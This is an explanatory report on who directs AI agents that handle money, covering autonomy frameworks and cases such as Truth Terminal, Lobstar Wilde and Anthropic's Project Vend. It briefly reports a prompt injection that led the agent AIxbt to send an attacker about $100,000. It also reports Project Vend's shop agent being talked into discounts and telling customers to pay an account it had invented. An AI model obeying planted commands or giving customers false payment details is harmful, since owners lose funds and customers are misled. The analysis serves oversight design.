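# Human direction and failure in AI agents that handle money

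## What it means for a person to direct an economic agent

An economic agent is a program that uses a language model and software tools to spend money or to trade, sell or promote things over many steps. People have given these agents crypto wallets, investment portfolios, shops to run and social media accounts with large followings, and often describe the agents as acting on their own.

That description leaves open which decisions were the agent's own when it makes or loses money. Somebody chose making money as the goal, gave the agent access to funds and wrote its instructions. Somebody may also have approved every trade. What a project advertises can also differ widely from what its agent does. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined ten crypto projects that advertise AI investment agents and found that only three actively traded pooled money. Two more used passive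 strategies, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. The researchers chose the ten for size and variety, so these proportions may not hold for the whole market.

### How an agent with a wallet works

An economic agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. By itself the model has no money, no clock and no record of what happened before. The software around it, called the harness, supplies these. On each cycle the harness assembles a prompt (the text the model receives) from standing instructions, the owner's wishes, current balances and prices, and notes from earlier cycles. The model outputs a request to use a tool, for example to swap $200 of one token for another. The harness checks the request, carries it out or rejects it, records the result and starts the next cycle.

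*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading event in which the harness called the model about 12 to 15 times an hour. Every call had to end in exactly one request: buy, sell or observe. ElizaOS, an open-source framework for crypto agents, runs a similar loop. Yu and colleagues point out that trading is an optional plug-in in ElizaOS, so some of its agents cannot trade.

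A session is one continuous run of an agent. When it ends, the conversation is lost unless the harness saved it. The "memory" of a long-lived agent is largely saved text that the harness pastes into later prompts, so whoever decides what to save influences what the agent does next.

Cryptocurrency is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, with no bank in charge. Each balance sits at an address, and moving it takes a digital signature that only the address's private key, a long secret number, can produce. A wallet is the software that keeps the key and signs with it. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, describes the key as a bearer asset because, like a banknote, it gives control to whoever has it. Mistakes tend to be final because ordinarily nobody can freeze an account or reverse a payment, as Marino and Juels (2025) explain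 in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. However, the issuers of some stablecoins (tokens that track a currency such as the dollar) can freeze theirs. With a bank card or a brokerage account, a company stands between the user and the money and applies its own rules.

Many agents never have access to a signing key. Algithami's survey sorts designs partly by how much access they have to one. Some only read the blockchain, some draft a transaction for a person to sign, some act under a limited permission, and some sign for themselves. A smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain that can hold funds, can enforce the limited permission.

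Several of the agents that Yu and colleagues studied funded themselves by launching memecoins, which are crypto tokens with no claim on earnings and a price that depends on attention. Truth Terminal, an early agent with a public following, became famous through one such token. People usually quote these holdings at paper value, the number of tokens times the last price, but a sale can bring far less. Suppose an agent holds 10 million tokens last priced at 10 cents, for a paper value of $1 million, and the only buyer is an automated pool containing 1 million tokens and $100,000. Under a common pricing rule, selling *q* tokens into a pool of *x* tokens and *y* dollars brings *y* × *q* / (*x* + *q*) dollars before fees. Selling all 10 million tokens therefore brings about $90,900 and pushes the price down by more than 99%. Yu and colleagues describe a similar collapse among people holding the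 tokens of 11 agent platforms, whose paper gains they put at over $2.4 billion at the peak. By the end of February 2026, these holders as a group had lost $191.7 million.

### Seven points of direction

People can shape what an agent does at seven places, and whoever is in charge at each one may not be the owner.

1. *Who chose the goal?* Goals can be very broad. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite the instruction to make $1 million on a retail platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. They compare instructions to contracts, which can never cover every case, so the agent has to fill the gaps.
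2. *Who wrote the standing instructions?* The owner's share of them, in settings or in words, is the mandate. The maker of the harness may write much more, and small edits count. Barton and colleagues moved one sentence about a 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph of their prompt to the first. The share of the model's reasoning traces that cited the fee went from 3% to 74%.
3. *Who approves each act?* A person may have to click before every purchase, only before large ones, or never.
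4. *Who has custody,* meaning control of the keys or account from which money can move? In Barton and colleagues' event, the agent's side could swap tokens but could not withdraw anything.
5. *Who sets the hard limits?* A hard limit is a restriction that software outside the model enforces, whatever the model's output. "Never spend more than a tenth" in a prompt is only a request. Users in the same event had both sorts of control: a trade-size slider that changed the prompt, and a maximum trade size that blocked anything larger.
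6. *Who restarts and repairs the agent?* Sessions crash, saved notes go stale, and prompts turn out to mislead. Barton and colleagues revised theirs 24 times in about three weeks before launch.
7. *Who does what the agent cannot?* Leases need a signature and boxes need carrying. A person who does these jobs can also refuse, or quietly correct a mistake.

The answers can differ from one point to another. Users in that event could not pick individual trades during normal operation, but they wrote strategies, capped trade sizes and could pause their agents. Calling those agents "autonomous" is accurate at the third point and misleading at most of the others.

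### Oversight, and influence by strangers

Directing an agent means shaping what it does, while overseeing it means watching it with the power to stop or correct it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring and intervention to reduce risk, and they treat it as a separate layer around the task. In their hospital example, the radiologist who uses an AI scan reader is part of the task, and the senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is part of the oversight. With a trading agent, the owner who writes the strategy directs it, and a risk officer who reads the log and can pause trading oversees it. One person often does both jobs, and approving each of the agent's actions involves some direction and some oversight.

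To oversee an agent, a person must be able to intervene in time as well as watch it. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they cannot prevent. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people have to put guardrails in place beforehand. Some agents are slower, and a person could follow one that acts every four or five minutes until they needed to sleep.

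Fewer approvals do not necessarily mean less attention. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, analysed millions of interactions for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users of the company's coding agent approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often when something looked wrong. They had moved from directing the agent towards overseeing it.

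An agent's prompt may include social media posts, web pages and emails, which anyone can write. Anthropic uses the word "principals" for the parties its models are meant to help: the company itself, the businesses that build on its models, and the end users. Somebody who plants a command in a web page is none of these. Marino and Juels mention AIxbt, a crypto agent that sent an attacker about $100,000 worth of cryptocurrency after an injected command. A human caused that transfer, but it would be odd to call the agent human-directed for that reason, or to call the transfer the agent's own decision.

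### Two published schemes, tried on money

Engineers have graded automation on single scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea remote control and mentions the levels of driving automation. For its own risk ratings, it adopts a newer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). That paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user.

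When a person uses an agent to manage a portfolio, an *operator* (level 1) places the trades and asks the agent for a chart or a summary. A *collaborator* (level 2) splits the work with the agent and can take over its share. A *consultant* (level 3) lets the agent run the portfolio and answers its questions about matters such as appetite for risk. The agent contacts an *approver* (level 4) only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. An *observer* (level 5) can read the log and use an emergency off-switch.

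Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design choice, because a highly capable agent may still have to ask before each step. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act and depends on the agent's tools. A program that runs all day unsupervised but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

The separation is useful, but a single number for autonomy leaves out important differences. The five roles cover approval well but omit custody, hard limits and repair, so two agents whose users are observers get the same level even if one controls $50 and the other $5 million. Feng and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They compare a level 5 agent that earns revenue alone with a level 4 agent that fails to. A safety framework might rate the level 5 agent as more dangerous, but the risks are similar if one simple approval from the user would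 let the level 4 agent earn the revenue too. However, they built the scale to describe how users and agents interact, not to measure possible loss.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate agents on four separate dimensions instead of giving each a single number. Autonomy runs from 0 (the agent acts only as its principal dictates) to 5 (no oversight or control). The other three are efficacy, or how much the agent can change its surroundings; the complexity of the goals it can pursue; and generality, or the range of tasks it can do. In one of their examples of efficacy, an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades differs greatly from one that executes trades worth millions of dollars.

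In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, an agent's efficacy depends on its powers and its environment. An agent with constrained powers scores 1 in a simulation, 2 in a "mediated" environment, where people carry out its suggestions, and 3 in a physical one, where it acts directly on tangible objects. Some crypto agents are hard to classify this way. An agent that trades play money is in a simulation, and an adviser whose client places the orders is in a mediated environment. But an agent that signs its own swaps has no human intermediary and touches nothing tangible, yet makes changes that nobody can undo. Scoring it as physical seems closest, since their definition of that category includes lasting and possibly irreversible effects. They also suggest that reversibility might become a separate dimension.

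On that reading, the same model with the same goal moves from 2 to 3 when it gets a key, and a tight spending cap lowers its score. The profile therefore reflects custody and hard limits, which the five roles leave out, but not authorship. An agent can score high on goal complexity because it handles many subgoals, even if its owner dictated every one.

### Two agents, one trade

An invented example shows the differences. Ana and Ben each set aside $5,000 in a dollar stablecoin. Their agents use the same model and the same company's harness, and both owners type the same mandate: buy memecoins that are gaining attention, and sell anything that falls by a third. In the same minute, both agents swap $200 for the same token.

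Ana's agent drafts each transaction and shows it to her, and no funds move until she signs. She has set no limits on the size of the transactions or on which tokens the agent may propose. Ben's agent trades without asking for his approval. His money sits in a smart contract that lets the agent swap among twelve listed tokens, up to $250 at a time and $500 of purchases a day, and gives it no way to send funds anywhere else.

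| Question | Ana's agent | Ben's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal? | Ana | Ben |
| Who wrote the standing instructions? | The harness company, plus Ana's mandate | The harness company, plus Ben's mandate |
| Who approves each act? | Ana, every time | Nobody |
| Who has custody? | Ana alone holds the key | Ben can withdraw; the agent's key can only swap |
| Who sets hard limits? | Nobody | Ben, in the smart contract |
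| Who restarts and repairs it? | The company's engineers | The company's engineers |
| Who does what it cannot? | Ana, who passed the exchange's identity check | Ben, who did the same |

On Feng and colleagues' scale, Ben is close to an observer, though he can do more than switch the agent off. Ana is harder to place. Her agent does all the planning and needs only her signature, which sounds like level 4, but Feng and colleagues also list waiting for approval before any action as a feature of level 1. Either way, Ben's agent is the more autonomous of the two, but it can spend at most $500 a day, while Ana can lose all $5,000 with one careless signature.

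Marino and Juels report that an agent named Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Ben's contract would reject an oversized order like this every time, while Ana would catch it if she read the figure. If an attacker planted a command to send everything to a stranger's address, Ben's contract would block the transfer, but Ana would let it through if the request looked routine.

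The best numbers on how carefully people read repeated approval requests come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts in the company's coding agent. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with that check, and the testers had no project or money of their own at stake, so Ana may well do better, though she would probably still tire somewhat. Users of the coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, which suggests Ana might get more from approving a weekly plan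 than from approving every swap.

Ana is better protected than Ben against the agent's poor judgement. Ben's contract allows any order under $250 for a token on his list, however foolish the purchase. Ana might know that the token's promoter has a bad record, or notice that the agent has misread "falls by a third". But relying on her causes delays, since a sale that comes up at three in the morning has to wait until she wakes.

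Ana and Ben can both miss slow losses. Suppose each agent buys $500 of tokens a day and sells them again, paying the 2.3% fee per swap in Barton and colleagues' market. With prices flat, that costs about $23 a day, or nearly $700 a month. Each swap is within Ben's limits and looks to Ana much like the one before. Only someone who added up the fees would see the problem, and neither arrangement makes anyone responsible for doing that.

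## Case reports: two agents with a wallet and a public following

Nobody can dispute who approved the trades in the invented examples of Ana and Ben, but people do dispute it for real agents, including the famous Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde. Truth Terminal became known in 2024 as an AI that had made itself a millionaire. Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger all of its holdings in a memecoin in February 2026. Each had a wallet, a large following on X (formerly Twitter) and an owner who talked about the project in public. Most of what outsiders know about either agent comes from its owner.

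### How Andy Ayrey built Truth Terminal

In March 2024 Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, launched Infinite Backrooms, a website where two copies of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus talked to each other endlessly. Pirate Wires reported about 9,000 conversations in its 2025 profile of Ayrey. In one, the two copies made up a religion about "goatse", a shock image from the early web. Ayrey then wrote a paper on religions invented by AI, with help from another copy of Claude.

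Truth Terminal is a version of Llama 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. Ayrey fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on text he chose. According to *Truth terminal a reconstruction of events*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that text was about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations plus the paper. According to Pirate Wires, Ayrey had wanted a copy of himself, built from his own chats with Claude, but a mistake in his code filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused a request. The resulting model wrote like a crude, attention-seeking teenager. The two accounts may describe overlapping data. In both, Ayrey's choices largely determined the agent's favourite subjects before it had posted anything, though in the Pirate Wires account his coding mistake also contributed.

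The harness pushed the model towards posting as well. The model wrote commands into a simulated terminal, including one that sent a post to X. A sample of the terminal's text includes a reminder, in capitals, to return to Twitter "ALWAYS", and calls the posting command the model's best friend.

The account first posted on 17 June 2024 but did not mention goatse until 7 or 8 July. By then it had announced that it was switching to the forum 4chan for its information, and another user had sent it a question containing the phrase "deep shitposts". A model trained on hundreds of conversations of this kind will probably return to goatse once its prompt contains related words. If Ayrey was choosing which posts to publish, he may also have kept goatse out of the first three weeks. The LessWrong post treats the change as the activation of a "sleeper agent", a model with hidden behaviour that some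 trigger sets off, but the evidence doesn't require that explanation.

The account had 8,000 followers after a week, according to Pirate Wires. It had 63,400 by October 2024, according to Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become*, and about a quarter of a million by the time of the 2025 profile. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, was one of the first few dozen followers.

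### Who wrote the posts, and who published them

Ayrey and others described his part in the posts in ways that seem to conflict. In order of date:

- Mid-July 2024: Ayrey wrote on X that "there's no unsupervised posting yet". Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024) quotes the post.
- July 2024: Ayrey acknowledged that he prompted the model and then posted its output, according to Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*. In ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000*, he reviews what the model has written and releases some of it.
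- 15 October 2024: Arkham (2024), a company that analyses blockchain data, wrote that Ayrey had attached the agent to an X account so that it could "freely tweet autonomously".
- October 2024, after the GOAT token had taken off: Ayrey stated that the agent "writes all of its own tweets" and added, "I do not inject messaging into its prompting." The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* quotes both remarks.
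- 20 October 2024: X users attached a correction to a post about the agent. It describes a "semi-autonomous" bot that writes its own content, which its human creator curates and posts. Birdwatch Archive (2024) keeps a copy.
- 22 October 2024: Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, called it an autonomous chatbot that generates its content "independently".
- After the token's rise: Ayrey explained his method to Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. "I select branches on this," he said, meaning that he picked among possible continuations of the model's text and carried on from the ones he liked.
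- 2025: Ayrey mentioned to Pirate Wires "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet".

Ayrey's two statements are mostly compatible, because one is about writing and the other is about publishing. In October he said the model wrote the words, and in July he said nothing was published unless he allowed it. He did not deny in the October statement that he chose what to publish.

It is unclear whether he still approved every post in October 2024, when the posts moved the most money. The word "yet" in July suggests that he planned to loosen his control. The correction on X seems to show that he hadn't done so by October, but two of the three pages it links to concern the July grant and the third quotes his July post, so it may only repeat his earlier position. The 2025 remark shows that he was still holding some material back. Arkham's phrase was wrong for July and too strong for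 2025, but nobody outside the project can say whether it was accurate for the weeks in between.

A person who chooses which drafts to publish can strongly shape an account without writing any of its posts. Suppose one draft in 20 praises some token and the drafts are independent. A person who reads *k* drafts a day then finds at least one such draft with probability 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 64% for 20 drafts and 92% for 50. They could publish an endorsement on most days and truthfully say that the model wrote it. Nothing indicates that Ayrey did this. But "it writes its own tweets" doesn't rule it out, and by his own description he selected branches, so some of his choices were part of the writing process.

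### The grant, the token and the wallet

On 8 July 2024 Andreessen shared Ayrey's post about what the model would do with $5 million, and added "FREE @truth_terminal". He then negotiated publicly with the account and gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. On a podcast that October, he said that he had negotiated with the bot but in practice was sending the money to Ayrey (translated transcript in ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT*, 2024). The LessWrong reconstruction also reports that the funds went to Ayrey's wallet.

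The model's posts had referred to a bitcoin wallet before it had one. Andreessen said that Ayrey responded by building a wallet and giving the model access to it. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, a newspaper column and a weaker source, adds that the model first gave Andreessen an invented address, which Ayrey replaced with a real one before any money moved. The column also claims that the money would otherwise have vanished, which is doubtful because bitcoin addresses contain a check that lets wallet software reject almost any made-up one. Arkham credited the agent with creating the wallet, but Ayrey is more likely to have made it, since Andreessen and the column agree that he did.

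For its first purchase, the bot paid Ayrey $1,000 to build it a tool for generating images, according to Andreessen. Ayrey was the seller and also controlled the buyer's wallet. The price may have been fair, but calling the deal a negotiation implies two independent parties.

GOAT, the token that made the agent rich on paper, appeared in October. The LessWrong reconstruction gives these times:

1. At 10:11 pm on 10 October, Truth Terminal posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus.
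2. At 11:17 pm, a user replied with a link to a newly created token of that name.
3. At 1:16 am, Ayrey publicly asked the agent whether it endorsed the token and would buy some.
4. At 1:28 am, the agent posted its endorsement.

Many people concluded that an AI had created its own currency. Ayrey corrected them in a post quoted by DL News, saying that someone else had made the token and tagged the agent, "which then endorsed it". He didn't mention that he had asked a question himself twelve minutes before the endorsement. Since the agent read replies on X, his question very probably became part of its prompt. It was an open question that anyone could have asked, and he may not have counted it as injecting a message. Still, Ayrey, who made the agent, raised the subject, and if the July arrangement still applied, he also approved the answer.

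GOAT's total market value passed $150 million within days and later reached $1.3 billion. Truth Terminal held about $300,000 worth in mid-October and over $1 million worth by 18 October. People had sent the agent tokens for free, as the newsletter amistrongeryet pointed out at the time, so neither sum came from trading. Its wallet soon contained more than 300 kinds of token, most of them worthless, and Blockworks compared the wallet to a billboard for anyone with a coin to promote.

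Ayrey explained who controlled the money in the same October statement, and ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* has most of the text. He said he managed the agent's wallet and would leave its holdings alone until he transferred it to a trust or a similar legal entity. He also held 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000, all of which he had received as gifts. He said he had made no trades since the hype began because he knew too much about how the agent worked.

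That last remark identifies the main hazard of the arrangement. When the account briefly endorsed another token on 21 October, the token's price rose 30% within hours, so whoever chooses the posts of such an account can profit by buying first. To his credit, Ayrey disclosed his holdings and promised not to trade, but his followers had only his word for it. The sceptical news site Protos took a harsher view. Its article *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) describes the agent as a character that Ayrey manages, and Andreessen's grant as a gift from one man to another. That is right about the money, but it understates the model's role, since the model produced text that Ayrey had not planned and that strangers found funny enough to build a token around.

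The first well-described sale came in January 2025, after Ayrey had set up a foundation with human custodians who could sign contracts for the agent. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, Ayrey and a financial committee discussed how to manage the wallet without disrupting the market. They accepted an anonymous private offer and on 21 January sold part of the agent's FARTCOIN, another memecoin inspired by its posts. They used some of the proceeds to buy more GOAT. People made each of these decisions. The model may have had some input, since Ayrey told Pirate Wires that it repeatedly offered him all its memecoin money, but he evidently did not treat that as an order.

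Little is recorded about who owned the money after that. The foundation was a short-term solution, and the stated aim was to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. According to MDZ's column, the fortune is $66 million and the AI cannot spend a cent of it because there is no legal framework. That is misleading if the foundation still holds the money, because people could then spend it on the agent's behalf. The foundation had already sold tokens and, according to Ayrey, could hire staff and buy computing equipment. No report shows that the agent legally owned the money by 2026.

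### Lobstar Wilde, step by step

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, was much less involved with his agent than Ayrey was. He wrote about it as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. For some weeks he had run the agent on OpenClaw, a harness for personal agents, without letting it touch money or talk to anyone else. Then he got bored and gave it a wallet with $50,000, an X account and access to trading services, and told it to be itself and have fun.

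News reports describe a more demanding mandate. ForkLog reported that Pash had told the agent to turn the $50,000 into $1 million. In the launch post quoted by HODL FM, Pash wrote that he had told it to "make no mistakes". He may have given all of these instructions at different times, but none specified how much the agent could give away, or to whom. Reports disagree on whether the project began on 19, 20 or 21 February 2026, but they agree that the transfer took place on the 22nd.

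Strangers soon created a token, LOBSTAR, named after the agent, and arranged for the agent's wallet to receive a fee on every trade. They also gave it 5% of the supply, some 52 million tokens. When people begged for money in its replies, the agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent it to them and mocked them publicly. Pash found this very funny, and the attention led to trades that earned the agent fees.

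An OpenClaw agent keeps information in its current conversation and in files on disk. The conversation holds everything the agent has recently read and done. The files hold notes that carry over to each new session, including a description of the agent's own character, and the agent can look things up in them with a search tool. When a conversation gets too long, the harness prompts the model to save anything important to the files, then shortens the conversation by having the model summarize it.

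On the morning of the transfer, by Pash's account, this happened:

1. Pash noticed that the agent had done nothing for over six hours. The conversation contained a request with a tool name longer than 200 characters, and the company serving the model rejected the whole conversation because of it.
2. He tried to have the conversation summarised. That needed a call to the model, which failed with the same error. The step that saves important facts never ran either, because the harness triggers it when a conversation grows long and not when one breaks.
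3. He started a new session. The files survived, so the agent still had its character and its tools. The working conversation was gone.
4. He told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. From these it recovered its habits, including the gifts to beggars, but not the fact that it already owned 52 million LOBSTAR.
5. He told it to carry on as before.
6. A user asked for 4 SOL, about $310 in Solana's currency, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR to send.
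7. It checked its balance after the purchase, and only then. The balance was about 52 million tokens. It treated the whole amount as what it had just bought, and sent all of it.

The balance of 52 million was on the blockchain the whole time, and a single query before the purchase would have returned it. Pash therefore isn't quite right that knowledge of it existed in the dead conversation "and nowhere else". The old transcripts may have contained it too, since the agent had checked its balance in earlier conversations. Restoring an agent's memory from its conversations brings back what it used to do but can easily miss what it owns, so a restored agent should start by checking its balance.

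The crash may also matter less than Pash suggests. Even before the crash, the only safeguard against the agent giving away its whole stock was a number somewhere in a long conversation. Nobody had recorded the number because, as Pash says, it didn't seem like something to write down. A routine summary might also have dropped it. The step that saves important facts is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if the model recognises which facts are important.

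### What the transfer was worth

Pash puts the loss at about $450,000, COIN360 at $441,780, and ForkLog at about $250,000. All three figures are paper values of the same tokens. COIN360 also reports that LOBSTAR rose from $0.0038 to $0.011 as news of the mistake spread. 52.4 million tokens would be worth about $199,000 at the lower price and about $576,000 at the higher one, so each published figure could be correct for some moment in the rise.

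The recipient could sell only about $40,000 worth of the memecoin because there were so few buyers, according to Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*.

The agent was not poorer for long. People came to laugh, some of them bought the token, and the fees went to the agent's wallet. Pash reports that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day, six times what he had put in. That money came from people trading a token that drew interest mainly because an AI had just thrown away a fortune, and those who bought near the top and held on probably paid for the agent's mistake.

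### The decimal-error explanation

A rival explanation has spread alongside Pash's. According to Finance Magnates, the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent about 52,439,000. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) attributes the transfer to a decimal error in an older version of OpenClaw, then gives Pash's explanation without noting that the two conflict. A decimal error would mean that the software changed the amount the agent intended to send, whereas in Pash's account the agent sent exactly the amount it intended but was wrong about where the tokens had come from.

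Misplaced decimal points are a danger with crypto tokens because the blockchain records amounts as whole numbers of very small units, which software has to convert. The number 52,439 is also plausible because it implies a price of about $0.0059 per token, well within the range that COIN360 reports.

The decimal-slip explanation requires an unlikely coincidence. Pash and COIN360 agree that the agent sent everything it had, so 52,439,000 tokens was roughly its whole balance. For a decimal slip to empty the wallet, the correct gift had to be one thousandth of that balance, to the nearest token or so. But the balance depended on what strangers had given the agent days before, while the correct gift depended on the price of LOBSTAR that day. At the prices above, $310 would have bought about 28,000 to 82,000 tokens. If every number in that range was equally likely, the odds against such a match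 are tens of thousands to one. It seems much more likely that somebody started with the amount transferred, knew the gift should have been small, and removed three zeros.

Pash's explanation doesn't depend on such a coincidence, but it could still be wrong. The blockchain records how many LOBSTAR the agent bought just before the transfer. If it bought almost exactly 52,439, the decimal explanation becomes plausible again. The log of the agent's tool requests would also show the amount the model specified.

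Other accounts of the transfer are even less exact. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, attributes it to a misread request. Marino and Juels say the agent was trying to tip $100, while ForkLog reports that the agent itself later posted that it had meant to send $4. That post is weak evidence of what the agent intended, because a model's explanation of an earlier action is just more generated text, and the agent was entertaining a crowd at the time.

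### A check that would have stopped it

The simplest remedy is to record the balance before and after a purchase and send only the difference, which here would have been tens of thousands of tokens. Pash lists this before-and-after check among the things an engineer knows to do. He also admits that he knew about all these problems and still had an oversight.

The check belongs in the harness, where it works regardless of what the model loses in a crash. A cap like Ben's, on the dollar value of any single gift, would have been cruder and probably safer. With a limit of $500, the agent could still have sent beggars a few hundred dollars each. The software would have priced the mistaken transfer at $200,000 or more and blocked it, whether the cause was lost memory or a misplaced decimal point. A reliable price is sometimes hard to get for a memecoin, but even an estimate 100 times too low would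 have been enough to block the transfer.

### The seven questions for both agents

| Question | Truth Terminal | Lobstar Wilde |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal? | Ayrey, partly by accident, through the training data | Pash: "have fun", and reportedly $1 million |
| Who wrote the standing instructions? | Ayrey | Pash and OpenClaw's makers; the agent revised its own character file |
| Who approves each act? | Ayrey for posts in July 2024, unclear for October; people for the known token sale | Nobody |
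| Who has custody? | Ayrey, then a foundation from January 2025 | The agent could send funds itself |
| Who sets hard limits? | Ayrey, who later filtered its crypto interactions | Nobody, as far as Pash tells |
| Who restarts and repairs it? | Ayrey | Pash |
| Who does what it cannot? | Ayrey | Pash, and strangers it paid |

The second row has a complication that Ana and Ben did not face, because Lobstar Wilde could edit the file describing its own character and did so as it read. Pash says its taste for giving money away began with a book by Georges Bataille, who argued that societies must squander their excess wealth. If Pash is right, a mandate to have fun turned into a policy of handing out hundreds of dollars at a time, and no person wrote that policy. Pash saw this happening and chose not to intervene.

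Truth Terminal's independence looks weakest in the last row. Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website* describes an attempt to register a web address for GOAT. The attempt required Ayrey's security codes, and then a person to sort out a fault with the registration company. Before anyone fixed the fault, a thief took over the site and used it to rob visitors. Lobstar Wilde paid people $500 each for errands such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone, and turned down three who had faked their evidence. Its owner had opened the accounts that made the errands possible, but he did not have to run them himself.

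The loss in the second case, Lobstar Wilde, came shortly after the agent's owner, Pash, had stepped in. Pash chose to start a new session, chose to rebuild the agent's memory from old conversations, and told it to carry on without asking what was in the wallet. These human decisions contributed most to the transfer, so the two cases are not simply a puppet and a free agent. Counting only approvals would miss these decisions and make Lobstar Wilde appear fully autonomous that day.

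### What an owner's story can establish

Only an agent's owner can see its prompts, error messages and unsent drafts. Without Pash's account, outsiders would know that 52 million tokens had moved but could only guess why. His account is good evidence that an agent can keep its habits after a restart but lose its knowledge of its own money. One believable example is enough to show that this failure is possible, and the mechanism he describes could affect any agent that relies on its conversation to keep track of what it owns.

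It can't show how often this happens. It also can't show that the restart was decisive, since nobody ran the same agent through the same day without a restart.

Owners' interests also affect how credible their statements are. Ayrey's July 2024 statement that there was no unsupervised posting is easier to believe because it undercut an appealing story about an AI acting on its own. When he said in October that the agent wrote everything itself, he held GOAT worth $490,000, and the agent's mystique supported the price. The October statement may still be true, and in it he also admitted to controlling the wallet. Pash's confession was somewhat embarrassing for him as an engineer, but it also drew attention to a token that paid fees to his agent.

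In cases like these, outsiders can check transfers on the blockchain and the times of posts, which is how we know that twelve minutes separated Ayrey's question from the endorsement. Outsiders can't see unpublished drafts or private prompts unless the owner shares them. Andreessen said he was convinced that Truth Terminal was real by chat logs, which he got from Ayrey. Proving that no person is behind an account takes other methods, which fall under outside measurement.

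The large number of articles adds little independent evidence. Most reports on Truth Terminal rely on the same few posts by Ayrey, and the coverage of Lobstar Wilde relies on Pash and a few public transactions.

Press coverage also distorts how common each kind of failure seems. Suppose 100 agents lose money slowly through fees and 10 lose it in one spectacular blunder. If reporters cover 1% of the slow losses and 90% of the blunders, readers will hear of one slow loss and nine blunders, and will conclude that blunders are nine times as common when they are a tenth as common. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the error is hard to doubt. The trading fees that could cost Ana and Ben nearly $700 a month would not make the news.

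Fame also changes what can go wrong. Lobstar Wilde had 52 million tokens to lose because strangers had noticed it and made a coin in its name, and its fame also drew people who asked it for money. Truth Terminal's fortune was a gift from people who wanted its attention. An agent that orders stock for a shop has no fans to give it a fortune, but it could still restart after a crash with its habits intact and the wrong figure for how much money it has.

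## Field trials: shops and a café run by agents

In a field trial, an organiser sets up a business for an agent, records what happens and publishes the results, whereas Pash and Ayrey explained their agents after the fact. The best-known trials all involve Andon Labs, a startup that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023. It built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business for testing models, before moving on to real vending machines, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

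### Project Vend, phase one

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt over Slack with customers, who were nearly all Anthropic employees. The agent's prompt included an instruction to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

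The customers and prices were real, but Andon Labs staged much of the supply chain. Its staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee, which came out of the agent's budget. They also played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The agent's email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment, so emails meant for suppliers went to Andon Labs.

The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into issuing discount codes and it let other people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would drop the codes, but offered them again within days. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account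 it had made up.

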